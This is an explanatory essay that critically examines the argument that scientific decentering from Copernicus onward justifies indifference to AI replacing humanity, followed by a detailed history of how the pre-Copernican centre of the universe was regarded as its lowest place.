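# Does the history of scientific decentering support indifference to human replacement?

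## The argument from scientific decentering to human replacement

The argument from scientific decentering uses the history of science to question whether it matters that humans continue to exist. Copernicus moved the Earth from the center of the planetary system, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and astronomers later found that the Sun is an ordinary star in one galaxy among billions. Many people see this history as a lesson in modesty, in which research eventually corrects humans whenever they think themselves exceptional. Proponents of the argument apply that lesson to the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day surpass and replace humans. On this view, wanting humans to continue anyway looks like the same vanity.

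A decentering is a scientific finding that supposedly removed humans from a central or exceptional position. In the dethronement story, these findings form a series in which Copernicus, Darwin and later science lower humanity's standing step by step. Human replacement is a future in which humans die out and AI successors take their place. It would end human continuity, which is the continued existence of human beings and of what they hand down. Successionism is the view that replacement would be acceptable or good, and some people who build AI hold it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. When one speaker said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, the organiser told him most of the room disagreed.

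Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Science has repeatedly removed humans from a central position.
2. So belief in human specialness is a recurring error, and its present form will probably fail too.
3. Valuing human continuity depends on that belief, or is an instance of it.
4. So valuing human continuity is parochial, and people should be indifferent to replacement.

Step 1 is a historical claim that historians can check. Step 2 is an induction from a run of past failures to the next case. It often relies on the Copernican principle, the working assumption that our position as observers is typical and not privileged. Both steps are about what humans are and their place in nature.

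Step 3 changes the subject to what is worth caring about, and it has two versions. In the first, people care about human survival because they believe humans are special, so they lose that reason to care if they stop believing it. Similarly, someone who insures a painting because she thinks it is a Vermeer has no reason to keep paying the premium once she learns it is a copy. In the second version, caring more about humans than about other minds already puts humans at the centre, in ethics rather than astronomy, whether or not anyone believes humans are special. A person who says "I never thought humans were special, I just want them to survive" has answered the first version but not yet the second.

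Indifference, in step 4, is the view that, other things equal, there is no reason to prefer human continuity to replacement. An indifferent person can still be appalled at the thought of machines killing everyone alive, because the killing would be terrible for the people killed. But suppose that the last generations live long, contented lives and just have no children, and that their AI successors know, enjoy and create as much as later humans would have. An indifferent person would have no preference between this future and one in which humans continue, so anyone who still feels that the future without humans lacks something is not indifferent.

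### The argument in pieces

People seldom state all four steps together. What circulates is a sentence here and a slogan there, and the listener supplies the rest.

The Irish Times' *Is Sam Altman, the 'father of ChatGPT', the most important thinker* (2023) quotes Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stating step 1: as science has advanced, people have found themselves "less and less at the centre". Accepting step 1 does not commit anyone to step 4, and Altman does not seem to accept step 4. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said that OpenAI is "very firmly and very proudly on team humanity".

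*Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a scholarly version of steps 1 and 2. One of its six authors is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present AI. The paper takes its list of decenterings from Sigmund Freud, who, as Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* recounts, named psychoanalysis as the third "Copernican" decentering after those of Copernicus and Darwin. It adds AI as the fourth, which overturns the assumption that humans stand "at the apex of intelligence". Cambria and colleagues argue that treating AI as a mere tool and imagining it as a rival super-agent are both defensive attempts to save a flattering picture of the human as "unchallenged center". This adds a psychological explanation to step 2, that the error recurs because people want it to be true. But they draw no conclusion about replacement.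 They hold that dignity "need not be grounded in cognitive supremacy", and they hope AI will be a partner in human flourishing, though they admit that in the much longer term it is unclear how or whether the collaboration will work.

Popular writers draw different conclusions from the same history. Risk & Progress' *Dethroned by Discovery* goes from Aristotle's Earth-centred heavens through Edwin Hubble's discovery that Andromeda is a separate galaxy to the planets now known around other stars, and derives the Copernican principle that "we are not privileged observers of the universe". Contrary to step 4, it holds that these discoveries raise the importance of humans as conscious beings in a universe that is discovering itself. *Copernicus Returns* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, speaking on a podcast, on "a cognitive version of the Copernican revolution", by which he means that human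 intelligence turns out to be one type among several with different strengths and weaknesses. His remark does not address whether humans should continue to exist.

Step 3 is often expressed as a charge of speciesism, which means giving a being more moral weight merely because of its species, on the model of racism. The best-known example in the AI debate comes from a quarrel between Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015. Roytburg explained in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) that the term meant someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also recalled asking what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answering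 that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

The wording may not be exact, because it comes from a plaintiff's memory of a private conversation about a decade earlier. Accounts also differ on the date. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, which follows Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, places the argument at a birthday party in 2013. Every version includes the insult.

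Page's accusation against Musk is not entirely clear. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains "speciesist" as caring more about the human species than about "a potentially sentient AI", which is narrower than Roytburg's gloss because it includes the possibility that the machine can feel. That possibility matters because the comparison with racism requires someone whom the preference could wrong. Musk's reply is also ambiguous. According to the Business Insider report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he answered that yes, he was "pro-human", and that he liked humanity. This could mean that humans count for more because they are human. It could also express partiality, which is caring more for someone or something because of one's relation to it, without thinking it superior. A father who saves his own daughter from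 drowning first need not think she is better than the other children. Philosophers disagree about whether the charge of speciesism applies to such partiality.

Jürgen Schmidhuber comes closest to combining the steps. He is a computer scientist whose laboratories developed the LSTM, a type of neural network that Google and Amazon built into their speech products. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he predicted that self-improving AIs would spread from the asteroid belt through the galaxy and eventually the reachable universe, and that humans would have no significant part in it. "But that's OK," he wrote. "Don't think of humans as the crown of creation." He suggested that human civilisation is an important step, though not the last, on the universe's path "towards higher complexity". In a 2012 talk, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, he had already called humanity "a small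 stepping stone" and told his audience to "be content with that little role". Schmidhuber leaves out step 3. He concludes that we should be content with being replaced because humans are not the crown of creation, but this follows only if being the crown was the reason we minded.

### Inevitable, good, or nothing to regret

Schmidhuber's essay also shows how easily three different claims about replacement slide into one another. He forecasts that AIs will do the spreading. He reassures the reader that this is all right. A few lines later he calls it "a privilege" to witness the beginnings of the process and contribute to it. A forecast, a consolation and a celebration have gone by in two short paragraphs, and a reader who accepts the forecast may feel that the other two came with it. (The forecast, incidentally, is about who colonises space. It does not strictly require that humans die out.)

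The claim that human replacement is inevitable leaves open how anyone should feel about it. When a doctor says an illness is terminal, nobody concludes that the patient's death will be no loss. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable, but in the same answer he allowed that it could turn out well or badly.

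Approval is the claim that replacement would be good and worth working for. Dan Faggella, the organiser of the New York symposium, wants AI to take over if it can carry consciousness and value further than humans can. Schmidhuber is warmer about replacement. Asked in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* about people who fear superior machines, he replied that humans will "no longer occupy the summit of creation" and should be "delighted" to take part in the universe's next great step. Approval is compatible with regret. A government may be right to flood a valley for a reservoir, and villagers who voted for it may still regret losing their village.

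Of the three claims, only the claim that replacement is nothing to regret amounts to indifference. Someone could think replacement very unlikely, not want to bring it about, and still believe that nothing of value would be lost merely because the successors were not human. Page's reported answer, that extinction would be fine as long as AI survives, is the clearest example on record.

If the decentering argument works, it supports only indifference to human replacement. To approve of replacement, a successionist must also claim that the AI successors would be better in some respect, such as being happier, wiser, or more complex. Indifference and this claim probably appear together so often because a person who sees no special reason to keep humans needs only a small advantage in the machines to prefer them.

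Much of the public discussion mixes indifference to human replacement with claims of inevitability. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Business Insider piece whose headline describes effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, as not caring if it replaces humans. The text itself opens with their belief that "technocapitalistic progress" is inevitable. Jan Kulveit, a critic who considers successionism false and dangerous, thinks that this mixture helps it spread. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) describes ideologies that present replacement as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". It traces their appeal to the relief they offer people who are uncomfortable building a technology they have reason to fear. On this account, "don't be speciesist" is one of several ready-made ideas that can provide that relief.

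A statement that sounds like indifference to human replacement can still express a wish for some human continuity. At the New York gathering, a researcher from a major AI company told the Vox reporter that "on the cosmic level", he was fine with humans not surviving at all. The phrase appeals to cosmic significance, or importance judged from the standpoint of the whole universe, if there is such a standpoint. But he also reasoned that AI systems learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. A man who offers that as comfort still wants what people hand down to survive, even though he accepts that people themselves might not.

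### Three ways of being central

The word "central" is confusing here because it has at least three meanings, and the argument uses all of them.

Central place is a matter of location. In Ptolemy's astronomy, which European scholars still taught for some time after Copernicus, the Sun, Moon, planets and stars go around the Earth, so humans live at the center.

Humans have central purpose if the world exists for their sake, wherever they are in it. *Copernican Revolutions* (2026), a post on a personal blog, borrows an example from the philosopher George Santayana, who observed that Dante's religion pictured the universe as a house built entirely for the needs of human souls. A house is for its tenants whether they sleep in the middle room or in the attic.

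To have high rank is to stand above other beings. The old picture of a chain of being ranked humans below God and the angels but above animals, plants and minerals. Schmidhuber's "crown" and "summit" are words for rank, and so is the "apex" of Cambria and colleagues.

These three senses of centrality, position, rank and purpose, can occur separately. A prisoner may have the cell in the middle of the building while the governor, who outranks everyone there, lives by the gate, and neither of them is the purpose of the prison. Writers on decentering nevertheless switch between the senses without saying so. According to an essay in UnHerd, modernity began with the discovery that the Earth is not at the center of an orderly "chain of being". But a chain of being ranks things from top to bottom, so its middle is not a place of honor, and the Earth's position in space is a separate matter. It is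 unclear from Altman's 2023 remark which sense he meant. On a podcast reported by Fortune (2025), he predicted that people would still feel like "the main characters" even in a world where AI does what humans used to do, which is centrality in a story people tell about themselves. When he told Axios in 2026 that people "need to be at the center", he presumably didn't mean their position in space.

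The choice of sense matters a good deal for the four steps. Copernicus changed the Earth's place, but vanity is usually about purpose or rank. Step 3 requires a belief that someone might plausibly have as a reason for wanting humans to survive, and few people have ever wanted that because of where the Earth is. So the dethronement story works only if the central place carried an honour that humans lost along with it. Since the 1930s historians have argued that, for Copernicus, this is close to the reverse of the truth, because the centre of the older universe was its lowest place.

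## Why the centre was the lowest place in the universe before Copernicus

Until well into the seventeenth century, European universities taught a physics derived from Aristotle, in which the Earth lay at the centre of the universe because it was heavy. Aristotle's universe had a centre because it was a finite sphere, with the stars on its outermost shell. Wherever one stood, "down" meant towards that centre and "up" meant towards the stars.

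Everything below the Moon consisted of four elements, and each moved to its natural place when nothing stopped it. Earth, the heaviest, fell to the centre. Water settled on top of it and air on top of the water, while fire rose as far as it could. *The Copernican myths* (Singham, 2007) describes what this explained. Stones fell in every country because "down" always pointed to the centre. The Earth was round because heavy matter had pressed in on the centre from all sides. It stayed still because it was already where heavy things go, and nothing around it could drag it away.

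As Singham puts it, Aristotle thought the Earth was *at* the centre of the universe, but not that it was the centre *of* the universe. In his view, the Earth's centre merely coincided with the universe's. He thought that if the Earth were moved to where the Moon is, a loose piece of earth would fall to where the Earth is now, rather than towards the Earth's new position.

Everything above the Moon was thought to consist of a fifth element, the ether, which never decayed or turned into anything else and moved only in circles. Birth, death, weather and decay happened only below the Moon. Aristotle had some evidence for this, since no records that had come down to him mentioned a change in the stars. But he and his readers also believed that what lasts for ever is better than what perishes, so distance from the centre became a rough measure of quality, and the Earth, at the centre, ranked lowest.

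In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle also discussed the value of the centre directly, in reply to the Pythagoreans. He reported that they put a fire, which they called the Guardhouse of Zeus, in the middle of the universe and made the Earth one of the stars that circle it. They reasoned that the most precious thing should have the most precious place, and that fire is more precious than earth. Aristotle replied that they had confused two kinds of centre. An animal's centre, he argued, is not the same as the middle of its body. The universe too must have a centre in the vital sense, "something primary and precious", and the Pythagoreans should look for that. But to the mere middle position, he wrote, "we should give the last place rather than the first", because what surrounds a thing limits it, and what limits is more precious than what is limited.

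The idea that the centre is a place of honour is very old, and historians who treat it as a purely modern invention go too far. The Pythagoreans held this idea, but they thought the Earth too lowly to occupy the centre. Aristotle kept the Earth there and thought the position the least honourable of all. The story that Copernicus dethroned the Earth depends on people having believed both that the centre was the best place and that the Earth deserved it, and neither the Pythagoreans nor Aristotle believed both.

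### How the middle of a sphere can be its bottom

In *A Persistent Myth*, Stoffel (2022) traces the idea that the centre was the lowest place to the change from a flat picture of the world to a round one. In the flat picture, the sky was above and the ground below. When astronomers made the world round, the sky was up in every direction, so the bottom had to be the centre, the point farthest from the sky on all sides.

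The centre is the single point farthest from the sky. If the sphere of the stars has radius *R*, a point at distance *d* from the centre is *R* − *d* from the nearest part of the sky, and that distance is greatest when *d* is zero. The centre is also the only point equally far from every part of the sky.

Stoffel adds that a round Earth gave people a more definite lowest point than a flat one, which must always have something further beneath it. Nothing is lower than the centre of a sphere, because anyone who keeps going past it starts to climb. Dante used this idea in the last canto of the *Inferno*, written in the early fourteenth century. He and his guide Virgil climb down the body of Satan, who is stuck at the centre of the Earth, and halfway down they have to turn over and start climbing up, although they have not changed direction.

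The habit of calling the centre the bottom outlived the astronomy behind it. John Wilkins, an English clergyman, defended Copernicus in a 1640 book that was later reissued with his earlier one about the Moon. In *A Discovery of a New World*, he explains a Bible verse in which the Sun "goeth down" by remarking that no part of a circle is higher or lower than another, since all are equally far from "the Centre, which is the bottom". Wilkins no longer believed that the Earth was at the centre, yet he still called it the bottom in passing, as if no reader would object.

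Stoffel distinguishes two ways of attaching value to places in the universe. In a vertical ordering, value decreases from top to bottom. One pictures the planets along a line from the stars down to the Earth, with the Sun about halfway. Motion and influence travel down this line from the top, and the line can be extended to God above the stars and to Satan beneath the ground. In a radial ordering, value decreases with distance from the centre. The source of power is at the centre, and its effects weaken farther out. Stoffel associates the vertical ordering with the Earth-centred universe of medieval Christians, and the radial one with Copernicus and still more with Johannes Kepler, the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses.

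The centre is the worst place in a vertical ordering and the best in a radial one. To tell whether the thing in the middle of a diagram of circles is in a position of honour, one has to know how the people who drew the diagram read it. Stoffel says the two orderings are his own model, which readers should judge by how well it fits the texts.

### The evidence for a lowly Earth

Stoffel dates the historians' correction from 1936, when the American historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy published *The Great Chain of Being*. In the passage that *A Humble Abode* (2010) reprints, Lovejoy disputes the modern writers who suppose that the old astronomy gave people a high sense of their own importance. He replies that for the medieval mind the centre was "the bottom of the creation, to which its dregs and baser elements sank". It was furthest from the Empyrean, the highest heaven. Since hell was at the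 very middle, the medieval world was spatially "diabolocentric", or centred on the devil.

Lovejoy presumably had Dante's kind of hell in mind. Singham points out how well that hell fits Aristotle's physics. Its innermost part is frozen and still, because fire is light and the heavier earth would have pushed any flames up towards the sky. Poetry is weak evidence for what astronomers believed, but here the poet put the devil where the physics textbooks put the heaviest and most inert matter. (Stoffel thinks "diabolocentric" an unlucky word all the same. It invites readers to picture the devil enthroned in the middle, when the point is that he is at the bottom.)

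C. S. Lewis, who taught medieval literature, made a similar point in *The Discarded Image* in 1964. He called the medieval model "anthropoperipheral" and humans "creatures of the Margin". Although medieval writers placed the Earth at the physical centre of the universe, they often thought of God as the true centre, and so they imagined the universe turned inside out, with the Earth on the outer edge. Both descriptions, the bottom and the edge, put the Earth far from anything important.

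Lovejoy and Lewis made their remarks in passing. By Stoffel's account, fuller arguments began with a debate between two Canadian philosophers around 1970, and reached a wider public only after the French philosopher Rémi Brague's 1990 essay appeared in English in 1997, as *Geocentrism as a Humiliation for Man*. Brague cites Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, in a passage that *Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism* (2023) quotes at length. Maimonides takes Aristotle's comparison of the world with an animal and finds their arrangements reversed. An animal's heart is in its middle, where the rest of the body protects it. In the world, "its nobler part surrounds its inferior part", because nothing outside the heavens can harm them. As bodies get closer to the centre, they "grow dimmer and their substance coarser". Brague found one medieval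 author, Saadia Gaon, who argued from the Earth's central position to human importance, but dismissed him as an exception. The 2023 article disputes that Saadia's view was so unusual.

Dennis Danielson, a literary scholar at the University of British Columbia, brought the correction to scientists in *The Great Copernican Cliché*, a lecture to the American Astronomical Society (Danielson, 2001). He began by quoting Britain's Astronomer Royal, who had recently written that Copernicus "dethroned the Earth" from a privileged position. Danielson said that almost all school science texts made the same claim, and that it did medieval cosmology an injustice. His article of the same title, published later that year, quotes the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who called the Earth "the most material and the most ignoble of all bodies" and the highest sphere the most noble. It also quotes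 the fifteenth-century Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola on "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world", and Michel de Montaigne, who placed man "in the lowest storey of the building".

Some of these quotations are more useful than others. Montaigne wrote decades after Copernicus's book appeared, so he shows only that the old picture was still familiar. Pico's phrase comes from a speech in praise of human dignity, and he evidently did not think that living in a low place made someone a low creature. All of the quotations are evidence of how these writers saw the Earth's position and material, not of how they saw humans. Many of them thought highly of humans on other grounds.

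The idea that the centre was the lowest place follows from the physics that every student learned, and Aristotle stated it outright centuries before Christianity. It doesn't depend on which lines modern writers have picked from two thousand years of texts, although some of those writers do have a case to make. Lewis was a well-known defender of Christianity, and Danielson, in a 2018 pamphlet for the Canadian Scientific and Christian Affiliation, complains that the dethronement story encourages people to think that science undermines religion. Catherine Osborne reached the same result from different texts in *Topography in the Timaeus*, a study of Plato and Augustine. She concludes that writers from Plato onwards, both pagan and Christian, put the ground people live on at the bottom of the world and the outermost heaven at the top. She adds that any reluctance to move the Earth did not come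 from a belief that humans had to have the most important position.

Copernicus's opponents had other reasons for rejecting his system. Singham, following the historian Thomas Kuhn, stresses how much working physics had to be abandoned along with the central Earth. If the Earth circles the Sun, "down" no longer means towards the middle of the universe, and nobody at the time could explain why stones fall or what keeps something as heavy as the Earth moving. According to Danielson's pamphlet, only a handful of people accepted the new system before 1600.

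### Raising the Earth into the heavens

Copernicus more or less swapped the Earth and the Sun. The Earth, with its Moon, took the Sun's old place between Venus and Mars, and the Sun moved to the centre. For anyone who still thought of the centre as the bottom of the universe, this raised the Earth into the heavens and moved the Sun to the lowest place.

At least one early critic saw the centre as a low place and objected to Copernicus putting the Sun there. The pamphlet quotes a complaint from 1544, the year after Copernicus's book came out, that he "puts the indestructible sun in a place subject to destruction".

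Copernicus seems to have expected readers to think the centre too low a place for the Sun. He compares the universe to a beautiful temple and asks who would put its lamp anywhere other than the spot from which it can light everything at once. He also seats the Sun on a throne (in Latin *solium*, a pun on *sol*, the Sun). Danielson (2009), in a chapter of *Galileo Goes to Jail*, reads this as an attempt to "renovate the cosmic basement", so that the Sun's new position would not look like an insult. Copernicus may also have sincerely found a central Sun beautiful. Either way, if his readers had already thought the middle fit for a king, he would hardly have needed to argue for it. In Stoffel's terms, he was recommending a radial ordering to people who were used to a vertical one.

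Galileo's evidence on this point is the most interesting because he tied it to an observation. A thin crescent Moon often has a faint glow on its dark part. In *Sidereus Nuncius*, his short 1610 book announcing what he had seen through his telescope, he works out the source of the glow by elimination. If it were the Moon's own light, it would be brightest during an eclipse, but the eclipsed Moon is dimmer and coppery. It can't come from Venus, because near new moon the dark side faces away from Venus. Nor can it be sunlight soaking through the Moon, because the Sun always lights half the Moon, yet the glow fades as the crescent grows. The remaining source is the Earth, whose whole sunlit face is turned towards the Moon at new moon and lights the lunar night as a full moon lights ours.

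This matters, Galileo writes, because some people exclude the Earth from "the dance of the stars" on the grounds that it has neither motion nor light. He has just shown that it shines, and he promises to prove in a later book that it moves, that it is brighter than the Moon, and that it is not "the dump heap of the filth and dregs of the universe". "Dump heap" translates the Latin *sentina*, the bilge of a ship, where foul water collects. He thus describes his opponents as thinking the Earth too dull and dirty to be a planet. Galileo was trying to win people over, and Stoffel notes that he knew very well how low the old centre had ranked and used this to his advantage. But this could only work with readers who recognised the picture.

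Kepler replied to Galileo in print within a few months, and he was less cheerful. Galileo had found four moons circling Jupiter, and Kepler wondered whether Jupiter had inhabitants too, and whether humans could still be the noblest of rational creatures if it did. He reassured himself with the Earth's new position. Humans exist to study the heavens, he argued, and they could not do that properly while sitting still in the middle. A surveyor who wants the distance to a tower he can't reach has to sight it from two places, and the Earth carries its astronomers from place to place. Kepler had used this method himself. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is at a different point in its own, so two sightings 687 days apart form a triangle with Mars at the tip. Stoffel mentions another advantage that Copernicans could see in this "mobile observatory". Counting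 the Sun, the Earth now has three bodies on its inner side and three on its outer side, the same middle rank that the Sun used to have among the planets.

Kepler's argument is awkward for both sides. He felt that the new astronomy might threaten human rank, as the dethronement story suggests. But he saw the threat in the possible inhabitants of other worlds, and Earth's move from the centre was part of what consoled him.

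By 1640 the Earth's supposed baseness had become a standard objection to the Sun-centred system. In Wilkins's summary, the argument from "the vileness of our earth" holds that its matter is more "sordid and base" than anything else in the universe. It must therefore lie in the centre, "which is the worst place", as far as possible from the pure and incorruptible heavens. Wilkins was reporting this argument in order to answer it, though modern writers sometimes quote it as his own opinion. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell describes the 1640 book as a case for the Sun-centred system that explains away the arguments against it. An illustration in the book gives the Earth the still startling label "Another Planet".

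The objection makes sense only if a planet's place was better than the Earth's. Someone who thought Copernicus was taking the best place away from humanity would have objected that the Earth was too good to be a planet. Kuhn, whom Singham quotes, lists a related worry among the theological difficulties Copernicanism raised, which is that if the Earth is a heavenly body, it can no longer be "a sink of iniquity" from which people long to escape to the purity of the skies. Kuhn also lists a loss. Humans had held a "focal position between the devils and the angels", which was never the highest position, and it was hard to say where that position was once the Earth had moved.

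The fullest recent statement of the case is *A Universe of Earths* (Danielson and Graney, 2026), which follows the idea of the Earth as a planet from Copernicus to NASA. Introducing the book on the Vatican Observatory's site, Danielson writes that the Copernican model "exalted Earth" by lifting it out of the putrid lower part of the universe and giving it the same status as Venus, Mars and Jupiter. He also calls it "a first-rate planet, a glorious wandering star". The claim about exaltation rests on what Galileo and the others wrote. "First-rate" is Danielson's own judgement, based on what astronomers have since learned about other planets, and a reader can accept the history without it.

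"Exalted" is also too simple a description of how everyone took the news. Stoffel complains that historians on Danielson's side have paid too little attention to the decades when the two orderings existed side by side. Some people accepted the new astronomy but still thought of the centre as the bottom, so for them the Earth had risen. Others had come to see the centre as the seat of power, and thought the Earth had lost its place there. Nobody has yet studied how many people were in each group, or when the balance shifted, as carefully as Stoffel thinks the subject deserves.

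## What still made humans important in an Earth-centred universe

Thomas Aquinas called the Earth the most ignoble of all bodies, but he also believed that God had made the Sun, Moon and stars for the people living on it. Maimonides had objected that no wise craftsman builds enormous instruments for a tiny piece of work. In his reply, quoted in Ünsal Çimen's *Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism*, Aquinas grants that the heavenly bodies far surpass the human body. But he argues that the rational soul surpasses the heavenly bodies by even more, so it is "not unreasonable" to think they exist for us.

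Aquinas thought that humans lived in the lowest place but outranked the stars, which existed for their sake. Many medieval writers would have agreed. According to Stoffel, the usual medieval scale of beings put humans above every other creature with a body, including the stars, and only a little below the angels. The reasons were mostly religious. God had made humans in his own image, become one of them in Christ, and died to redeem them, and none of this depended on where the Earth was.

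In his speech on human dignity, the source of the phrase about the "filthy parts of the lower world", Pico della Mirandola goes further, saying that even the stars, and the minds beyond them, might envy the human condition. His reason is that God gave every other creature a fixed nature but left humans free to decide whether to sink to the level of the beasts or rise towards the divine.

The belief that the world exists for humans was common, but people could give it up without changing their astronomy. In his twenties, Maimonides wrote that the purpose of the world is a wise and good man. Later, in the *Guide of the Perplexed*, he called it an error for man to imagine that everything exists "because of himself alone". He kept the Earth at the centre of the universe throughout. Nearly all astronomers still placed the Earth there when Montaigne asked who had persuaded man, this wretched creature,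 that the sky had been turning all these centuries for his convenience.

Stoffel (2001), in *Géocentrisme, héliocentrisme, anthropocentrisme*, finds that medieval writers very rarely took pride in humanity's central place in the universe, but fairly often believed that humanity was central to its purpose. His example of the latter is Robert Grosseteste, a thirteenth-century English bishop, who held that the heavens move only so that human beings go on being born until the Church has its full number of members. Grosseteste adds that any motion of the heavens that carried no star around would be useless, because it would contribute nothing to this end. His view of the sky is thoroughly human-centred, but it does not depend on the centre being a good place to be.

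### Writers who honoured the centre

Saadia Gaon came much closer to the belief that, in the dethronement story, everyone held before Copernicus. He was a Jewish theologian in Baghdad in the early tenth century who asked which creature God had made the world for. He observed that nature tends to put the most valuable thing in the middle, like the stone in a date, the yolk in an egg and the heart in the chest. Since the Earth is in the middle of the heavens, he reasoned, the purpose of creation must be somewhere on the Earth. It had to be humans, because earth and water are lifeless and animals have no reason.

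Brague points out that Saadia's argument relies only partly on central position. Saadia uses position to single out the Earth, but position alone would make the Earth itself the most precious thing in the world. He then changes his test, first to life and then to reason.

Abraham ibn Ezra, a twelfth-century biblical scholar, attacked the examples. He said that the yolk is the chick's food, not what the chick grows from, and that an apple is worth more than its pip because the pip is only potentially an apple. He also thought the Earth was hardly bigger than a point compared with the heavens, and that humans were less worthy than angels. He missed the easiest reply, which was that most people thought the middle of the universe was its worst part.

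Brague calls Saadia an exception but admits that his own knowledge "does not go as far as I wish". He also discusses the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote that nature "has set us in the center of her creation" so that we could look all around it. Brague denies that this is much of an honour, because humans are there as an audience, given a good view so that they will applaud nature's work.

Çimen adds Pico and Aquinas to the exceptions. Pico is a fair addition. In his speech, God tells the first man that he has put him at the centre of the world so that he can more easily see whatever it contains. As in Seneca, the centre offers a good view, which is an advantage but not a mark of high rank.

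The case that Aquinas linked the Earth's position with human importance is weaker. Çimen infers the link from Aquinas's beliefs that God made the heavenly bodies for humans and that those bodies circle a stationary Earth. But the reason Aquinas gives is the worth of the soul, which would be just as great on a moving planet. Brague was probably right that hardly anyone argued as Saadia did from the middle of the universe to the value of humans, but he was too quick to treat a central position as no privilege at all.

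### The privilege of standing still

Stoffel accepts the historians' correction, but he complains that most of its supporters have simply reversed the dethronement story, making the centre of the universe a rubbish heap instead of a place of honour. They then have to turn to Christian doctrine to explain why people who lived there thought so well of themselves. Stoffel thinks the astronomy itself gave people a reason to be pleased, because the Earth stood still while everything else moved around it. In his view, the Earth's central position was low and restful, rather than glorious or humiliating.

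Rest mattered because of an old principle that it is nobler than motion, since only a being that lacks something has to move to get it. This principle underlies a comparison with roasting meat that Stoffel (2018), in *Comme la chair rôtie à la broche…*, found in 45 authors between the fourteenth century and the nineteenth. Cooks turn the meat in front of the fire instead of carrying the fire around the meat. The Earth needs the Sun's heat and the Sun needs nothing from the Earth, so it seems that the Earth ought to do the turning. Copernicus used the principle himself, writing that since people think rest nobler and more divine than change, change suits the Earth better than it suits the universe as a whole.

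Anyone who believed in a motionless Earth had to explain why the splendid heavens moved around something so lowly. One explanation was that the heavens served humanity, and servants come and go while their master sits still. The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli argued in 1651 that the Earth, counted together with its rational inhabitants, is worth more than the heavens, and that the stars are its servants and not its mistresses. Francesco Eschinardi, another Jesuit, compared humanity to the King of Spain and the Sun to one of his subjects, and wrote in 1689 that it would be unseemly for the king to go round visiting his subjects when they could come to him.

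In 1615 the archbishop of Pisa told Galileo's friend Benedetto Castelli that since all things were created for man, it clearly followed that the Earth could not move as the stars do. Castelli passed this on to Galileo, adding that he might have changed his own mind if he had been clever enough to see the connection.

It is unclear how widespread this pride in standing still was. Stoffel concedes that few texts state it openly, and that nearly all of them date from between 1630 and 1700. He explains that people do not spell out what everyone around them takes for granted until somebody denies it. He may be right, but the texts would show the same pattern if defenders of the old astronomy had come up with the argument late, because they needed one.

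An earlier philosopher, Jean Buridan, gives Stoffel some support. In about 1334 he considered the argument that the Earth ought to move to get what it needs. He answered that it can receive this while lying still, because giving is what perfect beings do. He added that the Earth has no need to turn, since the sky's motion already brings each heavenly body in turn over its inhabitants. Buridan certainly thought the heavens moved to some human benefit, but he doesn't say that standing still was an honour.

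Stoffel also claims that people who told the dethronement story overlooked the Earth's motion as much as the historians did. This is a little too strong, because Bernard de Fontenelle, a French populariser who told an early version of the story in 1686, described Copernicus as loading the Earth with movements to punish it for its long rest.

Some people found the same comfort in a Sun-centred universe. In 1629 Philippe van Lansberge, a Calvinist minister and Copernican, compared the moving Earth to a mother who turns her children in front of the fire to warm them. Lansberge thought the Earth's motion showed that creation cared for humans, just as Riccioli thought its stillness did. Apparently both men already believed that the world looks after people, and each found that care in the astronomy he accepted.

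### What astronomers held against Copernicus

Physical and observational objections, which were serious at the time, did more than the archbishop's argument to keep astronomers from accepting the new system. Danielson and Graney (2014), who describe these objections in *The Case Against Copernicus*, consider the size of the stars the most devastating. That objection came from Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer whose measurements were the best made before the telescope.

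If the Earth goes round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, because we see them from different places. Nobody could detect this shift, which astronomers call annual parallax. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for it to show. But stars also appear to have a small width, which Brahe had measured. Suppose a star at distance *d* has an apparent width *θ*, and the Earth's orbit, seen from that star, has an apparent width *p*. For such small angles, the star's real width is about *θd* and the orbit's is about *pd*, so the star is about *θ*/*p* times as wide as the orbit. Brahe could measure *θ*, but *p*, which sets the size of the yearly shift, was too small to detect. An ordinary star would therefore have to be at least about as wide as the Earth's entire orbit, which Brahe thought absurd.

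His geometry was correct, but his value for *θ* was wrong. The apparent width of a star is an illusion produced when light passes through a small opening, such as the pupil of an eye, and nobody worked out the full theory of this until the nineteenth century. In Brahe's alternative system, the planets circle the Sun, and the Sun circles a motionless Earth. This gave the same planetary positions as Copernicus's system without requiring giant stars, and it agreed just as well with what Galileo later saw through his telescope.

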